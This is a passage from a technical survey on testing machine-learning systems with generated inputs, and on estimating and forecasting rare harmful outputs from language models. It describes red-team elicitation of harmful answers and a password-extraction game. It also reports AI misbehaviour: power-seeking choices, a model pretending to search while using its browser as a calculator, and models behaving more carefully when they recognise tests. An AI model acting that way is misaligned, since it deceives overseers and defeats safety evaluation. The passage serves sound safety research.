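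The choice of generator matters a lot. When van Breugel and colleagues replaced CTGAN with a VAE for tables, the errors in the five groups ranged from 24 to 38 points. They used the same training settings for both, so the VAE might do better with settings chosen for it. A developer could have noticed the problem in advance, because the VAE's records differed far more from held-out real data than CTGAN's did on general measures of similarity.

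CTGAN's failure in the same comparison would be harder to notice, because its error was below 3 points in four of the groups but 17.64 points in the group with 9% of the records.

3S Testing can estimate the uncertainty in its accuracy estimates by training several generators from different random starting points. Each generator produces a test set, which gives one accuracy estimate. The method reports the average of these estimates, with an interval of two standard deviations on either side. With five or ten generators, these intervals were narrower than intervals from resampling the real test set and contained the true accuracy more often.

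However, the interval measures only how much the generators' results differ. CTGAN's error of 17.64 points had a reported spread of 0.29, so an ensemble might have given a narrow interval around a badly wrong value. Similarly, if the carmaker trained ten generators on footage without mattresses, all ten would leave mattresses out, and their similar results would look reassuring.

### From group accuracy to rare failures

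Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method has trouble with very small groups. For groups with fewer than ten records, their intervals were 10 to 20 percentage points wide, and they advise collecting more real data instead. A case that occurs once in 10,000 records is rarer still, and a test set of 2,100 records has an 81% chance of not containing it.

Even if the generator reproduced such a case perfectly, the case would hardly affect measured accuracy. A failure on one record in 10,000 lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, while the estimates for the smallest groups in the table are off by about one or two points. Accuracy also weights all errors equally, so a harmless mistake counts as much as a fatal one.

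Like other conditional generation, the method also works only for groups that somebody has named and recorded in the data.

Another experiment looked for rare records without specifying which kinds of record were rare. It sorted generated cancer patients by the length of their latent vectors and treated those with the longest vectors as the least likely. The prediction model's accuracy varied much more among these patients and was sometimes poor. This suggests that unusual latent vectors are a good place to look for failures, but the experiment did not compare the result with rare real patients. A long latent vector is improbable under the bell curve that the generator samples from, but it may not produce a kind of patient who is rare in hospitals. Some rare kinds of patient could also come from a small region of vectors of ordinary length.

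3S Testing can also adjust a test set to match known frequencies. Van Breugel and colleagues trained prediction models and a generator on US prostate cancer patients, then estimated the models' accuracy on British patients. They took the values of a few features from British data and had the generator fill in the rest. The resulting estimates were off by about 2 points on average, while the accuracy measured on US patients was off by roughly 25. The method assumes that patients with the same values of those few features are otherwise alike in both countries. A developer could similarly adjust a test suite to match the share of driving done in fog, provided that the generator has learned to produce realistic fog.

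### Searching for inputs that fail

Many software testers search a generator's latent vectors for examples on which the system fails, rather than drawing random examples and counting the failures. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models in this role, using the same search method for all three.

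Each search starts from a seed, which is a latent vector whose image the classifier under test labels correctly. The program makes 25 slightly altered copies of the vector, generates an image from each, and gives each image the score

confidence in the correct class − highest confidence in any other class.

If the classifier gives "teddy bear" a confidence of 0.7 and the next most likely class 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the classifier made a mistake. The program keeps the vectors with the lowest scores, combines parts of them, adds random noise and repeats. If the best score stops improving, the program doubles the size of the changes. It stops at the first mistake or after 250 rounds.

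The researchers produced 100 seeds with each generator for each task. They recruited 364 people to judge whether each misclassified image still showed something from the right domain, such as a handwritten digit, and whether it still showed the original class. Two people judged each image, and it counted as valid only if both agreed. The table gives the results for the larger of the two starting step sizes.

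| Task | Generator | Usable seeds out of 100 | Misclassified images found | Valid images | Valid images still in the original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | VAE | 66 | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| | GAN | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Teddy bears | VAE | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
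| | GAN | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 |

The search found a mistake from almost every usable seed, but most would not help a tester. Of 95 misclassified house numbers from the diffusion model, people agreed that only 22 were house numbers and only 4 still showed the original digit. In most of the others, the search had turned the image into something else, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

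Maryam and colleagues made the VAE seeds for teddy bears by encoding real photographs and decoding them again. The classifier recognised only 14 of the 100 results, and this low number of usable seeds is consistent with over-smoothing. The comparison is weaker evidence about VAEs and diffusion models in general, because the researchers trained the VAE from scratch, whereas the diffusion model was a version of Stable Diffusion that had already learned from a huge collection of images before they trained it further on teddy bears.

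The search also discards any seed that the classifier gets wrong from the start, which removed 13 of the diffusion model's 100 teddy bears. Some of these may have been poor images, and others realistic bears that the classifier failed to recognise. The human judges never saw them, so the benchmark does not show how many real failures ordinary sampling had already found.

None of these numbers is a failure rate, because the program was designed to find mistakes. The search also stops at the first mistake it finds, which may be mild. A carmaker looking for severe failures would have to replace the confidence score with a severity score, such as the expected speed at impact.

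### Keeping latent vectors within the observed range

When a search moves a latent vector too far, the generator may output an image that looks like nothing real. To prevent this, if a change would push a number in the vector outside the range observed for that generator, Maryam and colleagues' program sets the number to the nearest limit. The researchers report that early trials confirmed this clamping is essential for keeping images valid, but they give no figures for the difference.

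Clamping also prevents the search from reaching some inputs. If a developer sets the limits at the lowest and highest of 100,000 draws from the bell curve, the upper limit will be about 4.3. In the flood example with a Gaussian tail, a noise value of 4.3 produces a flow of about 65. A clamped search could therefore never produce a higher flow, although real flows exceed 65 about once in 4,200 observations. Without the clamp, the search could reach a flow of 100 with a noise value of 5.5.

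A clamp can also remove rare cases. For example, a VAE might encode a one-in-10,000 case with one latent number close to 5. If the developer sets the clamp's limits from the range of all the encoded training examples, the case stays within them, because its own latent vector helps set that range. If the developer uses a sample of 1,000 examples instead, there is about a 10% chance that the sample includes the case. If it doesn't, the clamp will probably exclude the case.

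The clamp is loose for many other inputs because it limits each number separately. A random vector of 100 standard Gaussian numbers has a length of about 10. The clamp allows a vector with every number at the limit of 4.3, which has a length of 43 and which random sampling would never produce. Clamping can therefore exclude a real case with one unusual latent number and still admit a combination of 100 unusual numbers that corresponds to nothing real. Maryam and colleagues also conclude that better constraints are needed, and suggest using the shape of the latent space or detectors for abnormal images.

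### VAE filters and valid rare inputs

An alternative is to let the search produce any input and filter out the unrealistic ones afterwards. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used a VAE as the filter in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. The VAE encodes a test image, decodes it, and calculates how probable the original image is under the decoder's output. A VAE trained on digits should give a high probability to another digit and a low one to a picture of a shoe.

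To set the threshold, the researchers ran the VAE on real digits and pictures of clothing, and chose the value that best separated the two. For house numbers, they used photographs of animals and vehicles instead of clothing. They then applied the filters to the output of three older test generators, which change an image's pixels directly. On average, the filters rejected 42% of the tests as invalid, and they rejected every test from one generator. A tester who didn't filter such tests could waste a lot of time on failures that don't matter.

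The filters wrongly rejected only 0.3% of the real handwritten digits and 2.4% of the real house numbers. These low rates give little assurance about rare cases. If a rare case appears in one image in 10,000, a filter could reject every such image and its error rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

There is also reason to expect these rejections to fall on rare cases. A VAE that has averaged a mattress into an empty crossing will reconstruct a real photograph of the mattress badly and so give the photograph a low probability. The filter would then reject it for the same reason that a VAE generator would fail to produce it. The choice of threshold makes this hard to notice. Clothing is very different from digits, so a filter that separates the two well may still be poor at telling a strange but real digit from a meaningless one.

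Whether the filter rejects a test also depends on the model behind it. Dola and colleagues repeated the experiment with PixelCNN++, a network that predicts an image pixel by pixel. It rejected all the digit tests from a generator called DLFuzz. The VAE had rejected only 36% to 46% of them for three of the four classifiers under test, and under 1% for the fourth. Both filters had looked nearly perfect at telling digits from clothing.

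The researchers also added the VAE's probability to the search, to find images that were both misclassified and probable. This search found 5.6 times as many valid digit tests as the original method and 1.6 times as many valid house-number tests. However, they used the same VAE to guide the search and to determine which images were valid, and a search of this kind moves away from images to which the VAE assigns a low probability.

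Dola and colleagues suggest that the deployed system could also use the filter, and return an error instead of a prediction when an input looks too unusual. Testing the classifier only on accepted inputs would then make sense, because it would never have to classify the others. But a car that encounters a person with a mattress still has to respond, even if its filter rejects the scene. The carmaker would need to test the whole car on rejected scenes, including what it does after the error.

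### Deliberately rare latent vectors and newer generators

Some of the same researchers later tried to produce rare inputs on purpose. In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier work on test generation had not examined how rare inputs relate to failures. Their method borrows from combinatorial testing, in which a test suite must contain every combination of a few settings.

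If a generator has ten latent numbers and the range of each is divided into five intervals, there are almost 10 million ways to choose an interval for all ten, which is too many to test. But any two of the numbers have only 25 combinations of intervals, and each test covers one combination for each of the 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every combination of every pair. *CIT4DNN* adds constraints on the geometry of the latent space to produce rare vectors, and its tests targeted rare, failure-causing inputs more effectively than earlier methods did.

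This approach corrects one weakness of random sampling. A generator may be able to produce a rare case but seldom do so, because the case depends on an unusual combination of latent numbers. A systematic suite may include that case with a small number of tests. The approach does not help if no latent vector produces the case. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, Dola's doctoral thesis, reports that the method reaches 100% on a measure of test adequacy that the thesis also develops. A suite that scores 100% contains all the required combinations of latent features, but it could still contain no images of a mattress.

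Several other methods search for failures rather than for rarity. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024) describes SINVAD, which searches a VAE's latent vectors instead of making small changes to pixels. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches a GAN's latent vectors for images on which two classifiers disagree. It also rewards variety, so that it doesn't keep finding the same disagreement. With the same budget, it found four times as many such images as an earlier method that altered existing ones.

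Two recent methods mix real images. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, encode an image from one class and an image from another and combine their latent vectors as

z = (1 − λ)z₁ + λz₂,

with λ between 0 and 1. A small λ gives an image that mostly resembles the first but has some features of the second. Discriminators like those in a GAN push the result to look realistic. Up to about 62% of the images made in this way caused errors, as much as four times the rate of the best competing method.

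*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes a simpler version without the discriminators. The program moves three tenths of the way from one image towards the other, then replaces each part of the result with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. This keeps the output close to what the generator has seen, but it probably also removes any rare detail that has no entry of its own. The researchers generated 10,000 images per dataset with each of three methods and counted the images on which two classifiers disagreed.

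| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | Method of Duan and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Clothing | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| House numbers | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

The new method found the most disagreements on all three datasets. But an image partway between an 8 and a 9 may have no correct label, in which case neither classifier is at fault when they disagree. Duan and colleagues accept this limit and treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not a confirmed error. In the tests that compare an image with its original, they used another neural network to measure the distance between the two, and their images stayed closer to the originals than those of competing methods. They did not ask people whether the images kept their labels. In the benchmark of Maryam and colleagues, human judges often found that generated images had not kept their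 labels, so the counts in the table are probably much higher than the number of real failures.

A method can also raise these counts by finding common failures many times. If one suite includes 2,000 failures that are 8s that look a little like 9s, and another finds only 50 failures but one is of a kind nobody had seen before, the second suite may be more useful for safety. Duan and colleagues partly address this by counting the different pairs of classes that the classifiers confused, and their method did better on this measure too. But ten classes form only 45 pairs, so the measure can't distinguish a new cause of failure from an old one that leads to the same confusion.

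### Search compared with random sampling

If the carmaker's generator produces people carrying mattresses at a tenth of their real frequency, random sampling needs ten times as many scenes to find the failure. A search may not need any more, because it is guided by the detector's response and not by how common large objects are. The detector's confidence that it sees a pedestrian may gradually fall as the carried object gets larger, and the search can keep increasing the object's size until the detector fails.

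The detector's confidence can't guide the search if it stays high right up to the point of failure, as it might when the failure depends on a particular arrangement of pixels. The search then does little better than random changes. If mode collapse has left the generator unable to produce mattresses, no search of its latent vectors will find one. The search will return other failures instead, and the carmaker may wrongly take their number as a sign that the test was thorough.

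A search is also more likely than random sampling to select a generator's flawed images. A detector may fail on a blurred figure or a car with half a wheel, and a search for low confidence will tend to find such images. Realism therefore matters more in a search, and it is harder to judge for traffic than for digits. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues use a conditional VAE to make test cases for the vision networks in self-driving cars, such as traffic sign classifiers. They want the cases to lie within the distribution of real data and to reveal failures efficiently. A person can check whether a single image of a sign looks real, but a dangerous event on the road also involves movement, so the speeds, distances and reactions of everyone involved have to be plausible together.

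If a developer wants a failure rate as well, importance sampling can provide one from tests that favour unusual latent vectors, as long as the densities of those vectors are known. With φ(z) for the density of the usual bell curve and q(z) for the density that the developer uses instead, each failure counts with the weight

φ(z) / q(z),

and the average weight over all tests, with zero for every test that passes, estimates the failure rate under normal sampling.

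For example, suppose the system fails whenever a certain latent number exceeds 4, which happens in about one of 31,600 draws from a standard normal distribution. A suite of 1,000 such draws has only a 3% chance of containing a failure. If the developer instead draws the number from a normal distribution q centred on 4, about half of the 1,000 tests fail, and the weighted average estimates the original failure rate with a standard error of about 7% of that rate. The weights can be calculated because the developer chose q. A search that repeatedly selects and recombines vectors doesn't have a known q, so its failures can't be weighted in this way.

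Even with the right weights, the result is the failure rate on the generator's output, not in the real world. If the generator produces the failing scenes at a tenth of their real frequency, the estimate will be precise but ten times too low, and running more tests will not correct it.

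## Rare harmful behaviour in language models and generated prompts

Language models now write most of the synthetic prompts that developers use to test other language models, so the results on VAEs and GANs do not carry over directly. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), the industry's usual evaluation suites also include handwritten prompts and prompts from real conversations, and developers pick prompts for these suites because they are difficult, severe or adversarial.

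Suppose a pharmacy wants to release a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Its worst failure would be to recommend a dangerous dose. To test the chatbot, the pharmacy has a language model write 1,000 customer questions and asks the chatbot each one once. The test may miss the failure because none of the questions is of the kind that causes it. Even if one is, the chatbot may happen to give a safe answer, because it samples its answers at random.

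### What carries over from VAEs and GANs

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In its main stage of training, it learns to give a high probability to the next token of real text. This is training by likelihood, which a VAE's objective approximates. As with a VAE, the model can therefore generate a rare kind of question far less often than it appears in real text, with almost no effect on the objective.

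The over-smoothing seen in VAEs does not carry over to language models. If 1% of real questions concern infants and the rest concern adults, a language model can write "infant" about 1% of the time, instead of producing questions about an average of the two. Language models are also trained without a discriminator, so the theorem about what a small discriminator fails to detect does not apply to them.

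Common patterns can still become more common after the main training. Developers often sample at a temperature T below 1, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the 1% chance of "infant" falls to about 1 in 9,800 if "adult" is the only alternative.

Many models also go through a later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs. A common objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model as it was before this stage. At the optimum, the probability of a text x with reward r(x) is proportional to

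p(x) · e^(r(x)/β),

where p(x) is its earlier probability. With β = 0.1, a text whose reward is 0.3 lower than that of the others becomes about 20 times rarer relative to them. Actual training can narrow the output further. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, report that models trained with rewards to write test prompts often settle on a few easy categories of harm, even when the objective also encourages variety. The result resembles a GAN's mode collapse, although the training is different.

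The Lipschitz argument fails here because text is discrete. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, turn a vector of Gaussian noise into a prompt. They use the vector to compute a point for each position in the prompt, then replace each point with the nearest token in the vocabulary of a separate language model. A small change to the vector usually leaves the prompt unchanged, but at some vectors an arbitrarily small change swaps one token for another, so no constant L can bound the resulting change in the prompt. Changing a single word of the prompt can also turn a harmless answer into a harmful one, so the light tail of the noise does not limit how severe the answers can be.

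Eshra and colleagues used such prompts to estimate how often 12 models give extremely long answers, which waste computing power. They kept the prompts with the most severe results, generated variations that were at least as severe, and repeated the process. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The estimates varied substantially between models and between prompt distributions for the same model, so Eshra and colleagues offer them as a common basis for comparing models, not as failure rates in use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) avoids the problem of discrete text by searching among a model's internal activations instead of its prompts.

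### One prompt, many possible answers

A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 answers to a certain question, testing that question once will almost certainly miss the failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how common such low probabilities are. They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five models trained to refuse such requests. The requests used no tricks to get around refusals. For each request, they generated one greedy answer, by always choosing the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

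| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are percentages of requests, and a request that drew one harmful answer counts as much as one that drew thousands, so the results are sensitive to mistakes by the language model that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests with only safe answers would appear in the right-hand column. Only 17.9% of requests appear there for Olmo-3-7B, so the judge's error rate on that model's answers must have been well below one in 10,000. Some of the increase for every model could still come from such errors. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind are fallible.

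Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed. Broadwater (2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. The models looked alike with up to three samples per prompt, but their failure rates differed substantially with 20 to 100 samples.

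Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests takes more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They take answers from a variant of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then reweight them. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't easily use it.

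The wording of a request also affects the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and the probability often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about 1 in a million for the original wording to 19% for the most harmful rewording. A generated suite can therefore cover the right topic and still miss the failure if it includes only the usual wordings.

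### Forecasting the most dangerous query

Even if the pharmacy had an accurate elicitation probability for each of the 1,000 questions in its test suite, it would not know how bad the worst of 100,000 real questions would be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues propose estimating this by extrapolating from the riskiest questions in the suite.

They convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score,

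ψ = −log(−log p).

The score is −2.6 for a probability of 1 in a million, −2.2 for 1 in 10,000, 0.4 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%. It rises with the probability and can take any value, so every extrapolated score corresponds to a valid probability.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. This is a straight line on a graph of log S against the score, and it means that the excesses over a high threshold follow an exponential distribution. In terms of the limit theorem for exceedances, Jones and colleagues assume that the score has a tail index of zero. They support this choice by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training, and by checking how well the forecasts work.

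They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the suite. To forecast the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

The corresponding probability is p = exp(−e^(−Q(n))), where n is the number of queries. As n grows, −log p falls as a power law, so each tenfold increase in n divides it by the same factor.

For the main test, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query would elicit a harmful behaviour in separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The behaviour was usually writing one specific harmful sentence, because the probability of a model writing a given sentence can be computed in a single pass through the model.

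The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline, a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Low forecasts are a safety risk because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, against 2.4 for the baseline. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off. Errors were only 0.17 orders of magnitude in a limited experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword, but the probabilities there were much higher, which leaves less room for error on this scale.

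Jones and colleagues also tested less adversarial inputs. They used a language model to write 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) for various jobs and personalities. They then forecast the highest probability with which any of these prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned option in a multiple-choice question, such as one that increases its own power. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

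In both experiments, the same generator produced the evaluation and deployment queries. The results therefore show that the method can extrapolate from a small number of queries to a large one, but not that it works when generated queries differ from those of real users. Jones and colleagues state that they assume both sets come from the same distribution, and they leave cases where the distributions differ to later work.

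### What a thinned tail does to the forecast

An invented example with the pharmacy's chatbot shows how much the assumption matters. For simplicity, the line runs through two points instead of being fitted to ten scores.

Suppose that the top 1% of real questions have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000. At these points −log p is 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold step divides it by 1.5. Two more steps at the same ratio give 6.1 and then 4.1, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7% for the top 0.001%. Among 100,000 questions, the pharmacy should expect the worst one to draw a dangerous answer about once in 60 tries.

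Now suppose the generator produces too few risky questions, so that p at the suite's top 0.1% point is only 1 in 100,000. Then −log p at that point is 11.5, and each step divides it by 1.2 instead of 1.5.

| Share of questions | Real questions | Thinned suite |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, measured | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 0.1%, measured | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 0.01%, forecast | 0.2% | 0.007% |
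| Top 0.001%, forecast | 1.7% | 0.03% |

The second forecast is fifty times lower, although the suite is missing only a few of the riskier questions. About one question in 280 on the pharmacy's real line has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100,000, compared with one in 1,000 in the suite. The suite would therefore contain about one such question, where a real sample of the same size would contain three or four, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

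The slope of the line affects the forecast more than the size of the shortage does. If the generator produced every question above the top 1% point at a tenth of its real frequency, the line would keep its slope and shift by a factor of ten, so the forecast for 100,000 questions would be the correct value for 10,000, or 0.2%. That is about eight times too low, a smaller error than in the table, even though more of the risky questions are missing. The forecast in the table is worse because the shortage grows towards the tail and the extrapolation continues that trend.

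Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when a model answers each of n queries once. If questions outside the top 1% add almost nothing, this chance is about 12% for 100,000 real questions, but the estimate from the thinned suite is 0.6%. The chance can be far higher than the risk from the worst single question because many questions with small probabilities of a bad answer add to it.

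### When the suite lacks a kind of prompt

The straight-line forecast can also fail because the test suite lacks a whole kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the error in Jones and colleagues' forecasting method into several parts. Noise usually makes the forecast too high, which may help explain why only 34% of the original forecasts were too low. Curvature in the tail makes the forecast too low if the scores rise faster than the line. A rare, high-risk kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the suite always pushes the forecast down.

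A more flexible curve does not remove this last error. A generalized Pareto distribution with a free tail index can fit a tail that bends, but the fit contains no information about untested prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrate the problem with a game in which a language model has a secret password and an instruction not to reveal it. Most of the test prompts were moderately difficult attempts to get the password, but 0.32% were much more effective. A suite of 44 prompts usually had none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one, so the forecast tended to be too low.

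The researchers then deliberately narrowed the suite, drawing its prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the other families. The average squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. Of the published experiments on this forecasting method, this one is closest to the case of a generator that writes only mild prompts. However, it used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and the researchers chose the gap between the families, so the result does not show how large the error would be for an actual generated suite.

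The forecast also did badly on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The suite and the deployment set both came from WildChat, so a generator did not cause the error. Real prompts may have less regular tails than the model-written queries on which the method did well, but the two studies also used different behaviours and models, so this explanation is only a possibility.

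Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be very close by standard measures, including the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance, and still differ by an arbitrarily large amount in the tail. A close overall match between generated and real prompts is therefore no reason to trust a forecast made from the generated ones.

Their remedy is to train the model under test until the line fits its riskiest prompts. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. The training needs examples of the kinds of prompts that occur in deployment, and a developer with only a narrow generator does not have those examples.

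Angell and colleagues report more encouraging forecasts, but for an easier task. They pooled all 7,725 rewordings of their 309 requests, put a random 30% in an evaluation set, and accurately predicted the worst-case risk on the rest. Because each request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, almost every request had some of its wordings in the evaluation set. The result shows that one can forecast the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether one can do so for a new kind of request.

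### How varied generated prompts are

The evidence on whether language models write narrow sets of prompts is mixed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave many models 100 open-ended queries and found that each model repeated itself, even with sampling settings that strongly favour variety. Different models also gave very similar answers. If the same holds for writing test prompts, the pharmacy would gain little by asking the same model for more questions or using several models.

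Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found them weaker than they looked. The original study compared answers to the same query with answers to unrelated queries. Much of the measured similarity arose because answers to the same question naturally have more in common. Some similarity remained after the re-analysis allowed for this, and the paper does not settle whether the effect is real. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the instructions reliably increased variety, so a developer may be able to avoid some repetition by asking for questions in different ways.

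Guided generation can find more kinds of failure than fixed benchmarks do. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alternates between two kinds of search. In the first, a language model is given a sample of the questions so far and writes one on a different topic. In the second, it writes variations on a promising question to test whether the failure recurs. Another program then groups the failures by topic and type of error.

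For four models, the system found 10 to 19 groups of failures, while existing benchmarks found 2 to 6. The total number of grouped failures was similar for most of the models, so more failures alone don't explain the larger number of groups. Part of the difference could come from splitting one weakness into several groups. Huang and colleagues also limited the search to questions with checkable answers, so they found factual and reasoning errors, not harmful behaviour. Their result still shows that tests written by language models can be at least as broad as tests written by people.

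More variety can make prompts less realistic. *PQR* (2026) used several methods to generate questions for a shopping assistant and compared them with real shoppers' questions about 100 products. Methods that rewrote individual questions produced nearly as much variety as the shoppers did, but their questions were less realistic. Methods that improved the generator's instructions produced questions of more realistic length but with less variety. Combining the two approaches worked fairly well on both measures.

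A suite can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) studied a system that answers questions from a collection of documents, and found that generated questions drew on many more documents than real users' questions did. Real users mostly asked about a few everyday matters, such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Always returning the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real questions but only 0.233 on the generated ones.

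By this measure, the generated suite was broader. But a language model had written the suite's questions from the documents, so the documents contained all the answers. Nearly half of the real questions needed live information or a refusal, and standard generated suites do not test these cases. Questions written from the pharmacy's medicine leaflets would cover every medicine in them, but would not include a customer asking about a drug that no leaflet mentions. A chatbot that invents a dose for such a drug could therefore pass the whole suite.

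Generated questions also tend to be longer than real ones. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found this in a small comparison of 51 human and 31 generated search queries, and *Beyond Benchmark Scores* describes real queries as short and direct, often a single phrase. A short question leaves more for a chatbot to guess. For example, "Dose for baby" omits the medicine and the child's weight, which a carefully written question would probably include.

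*The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) describes another way a generated query can look unusual without being a real rare case. The language model may use a concept that is prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the queries people wrote. Common measures of variety do not distinguish such a concept from one that a few people used. The paper cites earlier work in which generated queries had more varied sentence structures than human ones but led to different evaluation results. The pharmacy's suite could therefore gain variety from technical terms that customers never use, while still lacking customers' odd phrasings.

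Asking the generator to imagine different customers may not solve the problem. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared the survey answers of real people with those of four language models playing people of the same backgrounds. The models treated background as a much better predictor of attitudes than it is, and more capable models had the same fault. Surveys are not test prompts, but a generator with this fault would write typical questions for an elderly customer or a new parent, and probably too few unusual ones.

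### Prompts from real conversations

A developer that already runs a chatbot can instead take prompts from its past conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled past ChatGPT conversations at random, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. They counted how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared these rates with the rates seen after the new model's release.

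For misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts on the same categories. Those challenging prompts were also real, but OpenAI had selected them because they had caused misbehaviour before. The comparison is evidence that a deliberately difficult test set poorly predicts changes in failure rates, whether people or language models write it. It does not measure what a language model leaves out when it writes prompts.

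Some predictions were far off even with real prompts. GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator, while pretending to search, about 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most such errors to differences between the test and real environments rather than between the old and new conversations.

A model may also recognise artificial prompts as a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a language model to identify evaluations, it flagged at least 98.9% of the conversations in each of several standard test suites, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If the pharmacy's chatbot is more careful when it recognises a test, a suite could include a question that triggers the failure in real use and still not reveal it.

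A company without its own records can use public conversations, with some loss of accuracy. Predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44 with prompts from WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a suite that combines real questions, expert questions for rare situations, and generated prompts to fill the remaining gaps. Its developers warn that a set of only polished expert questions would miss important failures.

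Tests that replay real conversations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of a million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of including. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards. But if a failure depends on a capability the old model lacked, past conversations may not include the prompts that cause it.

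## Checking extreme values against real data

A developer who suspects that a generator has lost its extreme values can compare its output with real data it wasn't trained on. The usual similarity scores barely change when the extremes are missing, so the comparison needs a measure that is sensitive to them.

### Why the usual scores miss a lost tail

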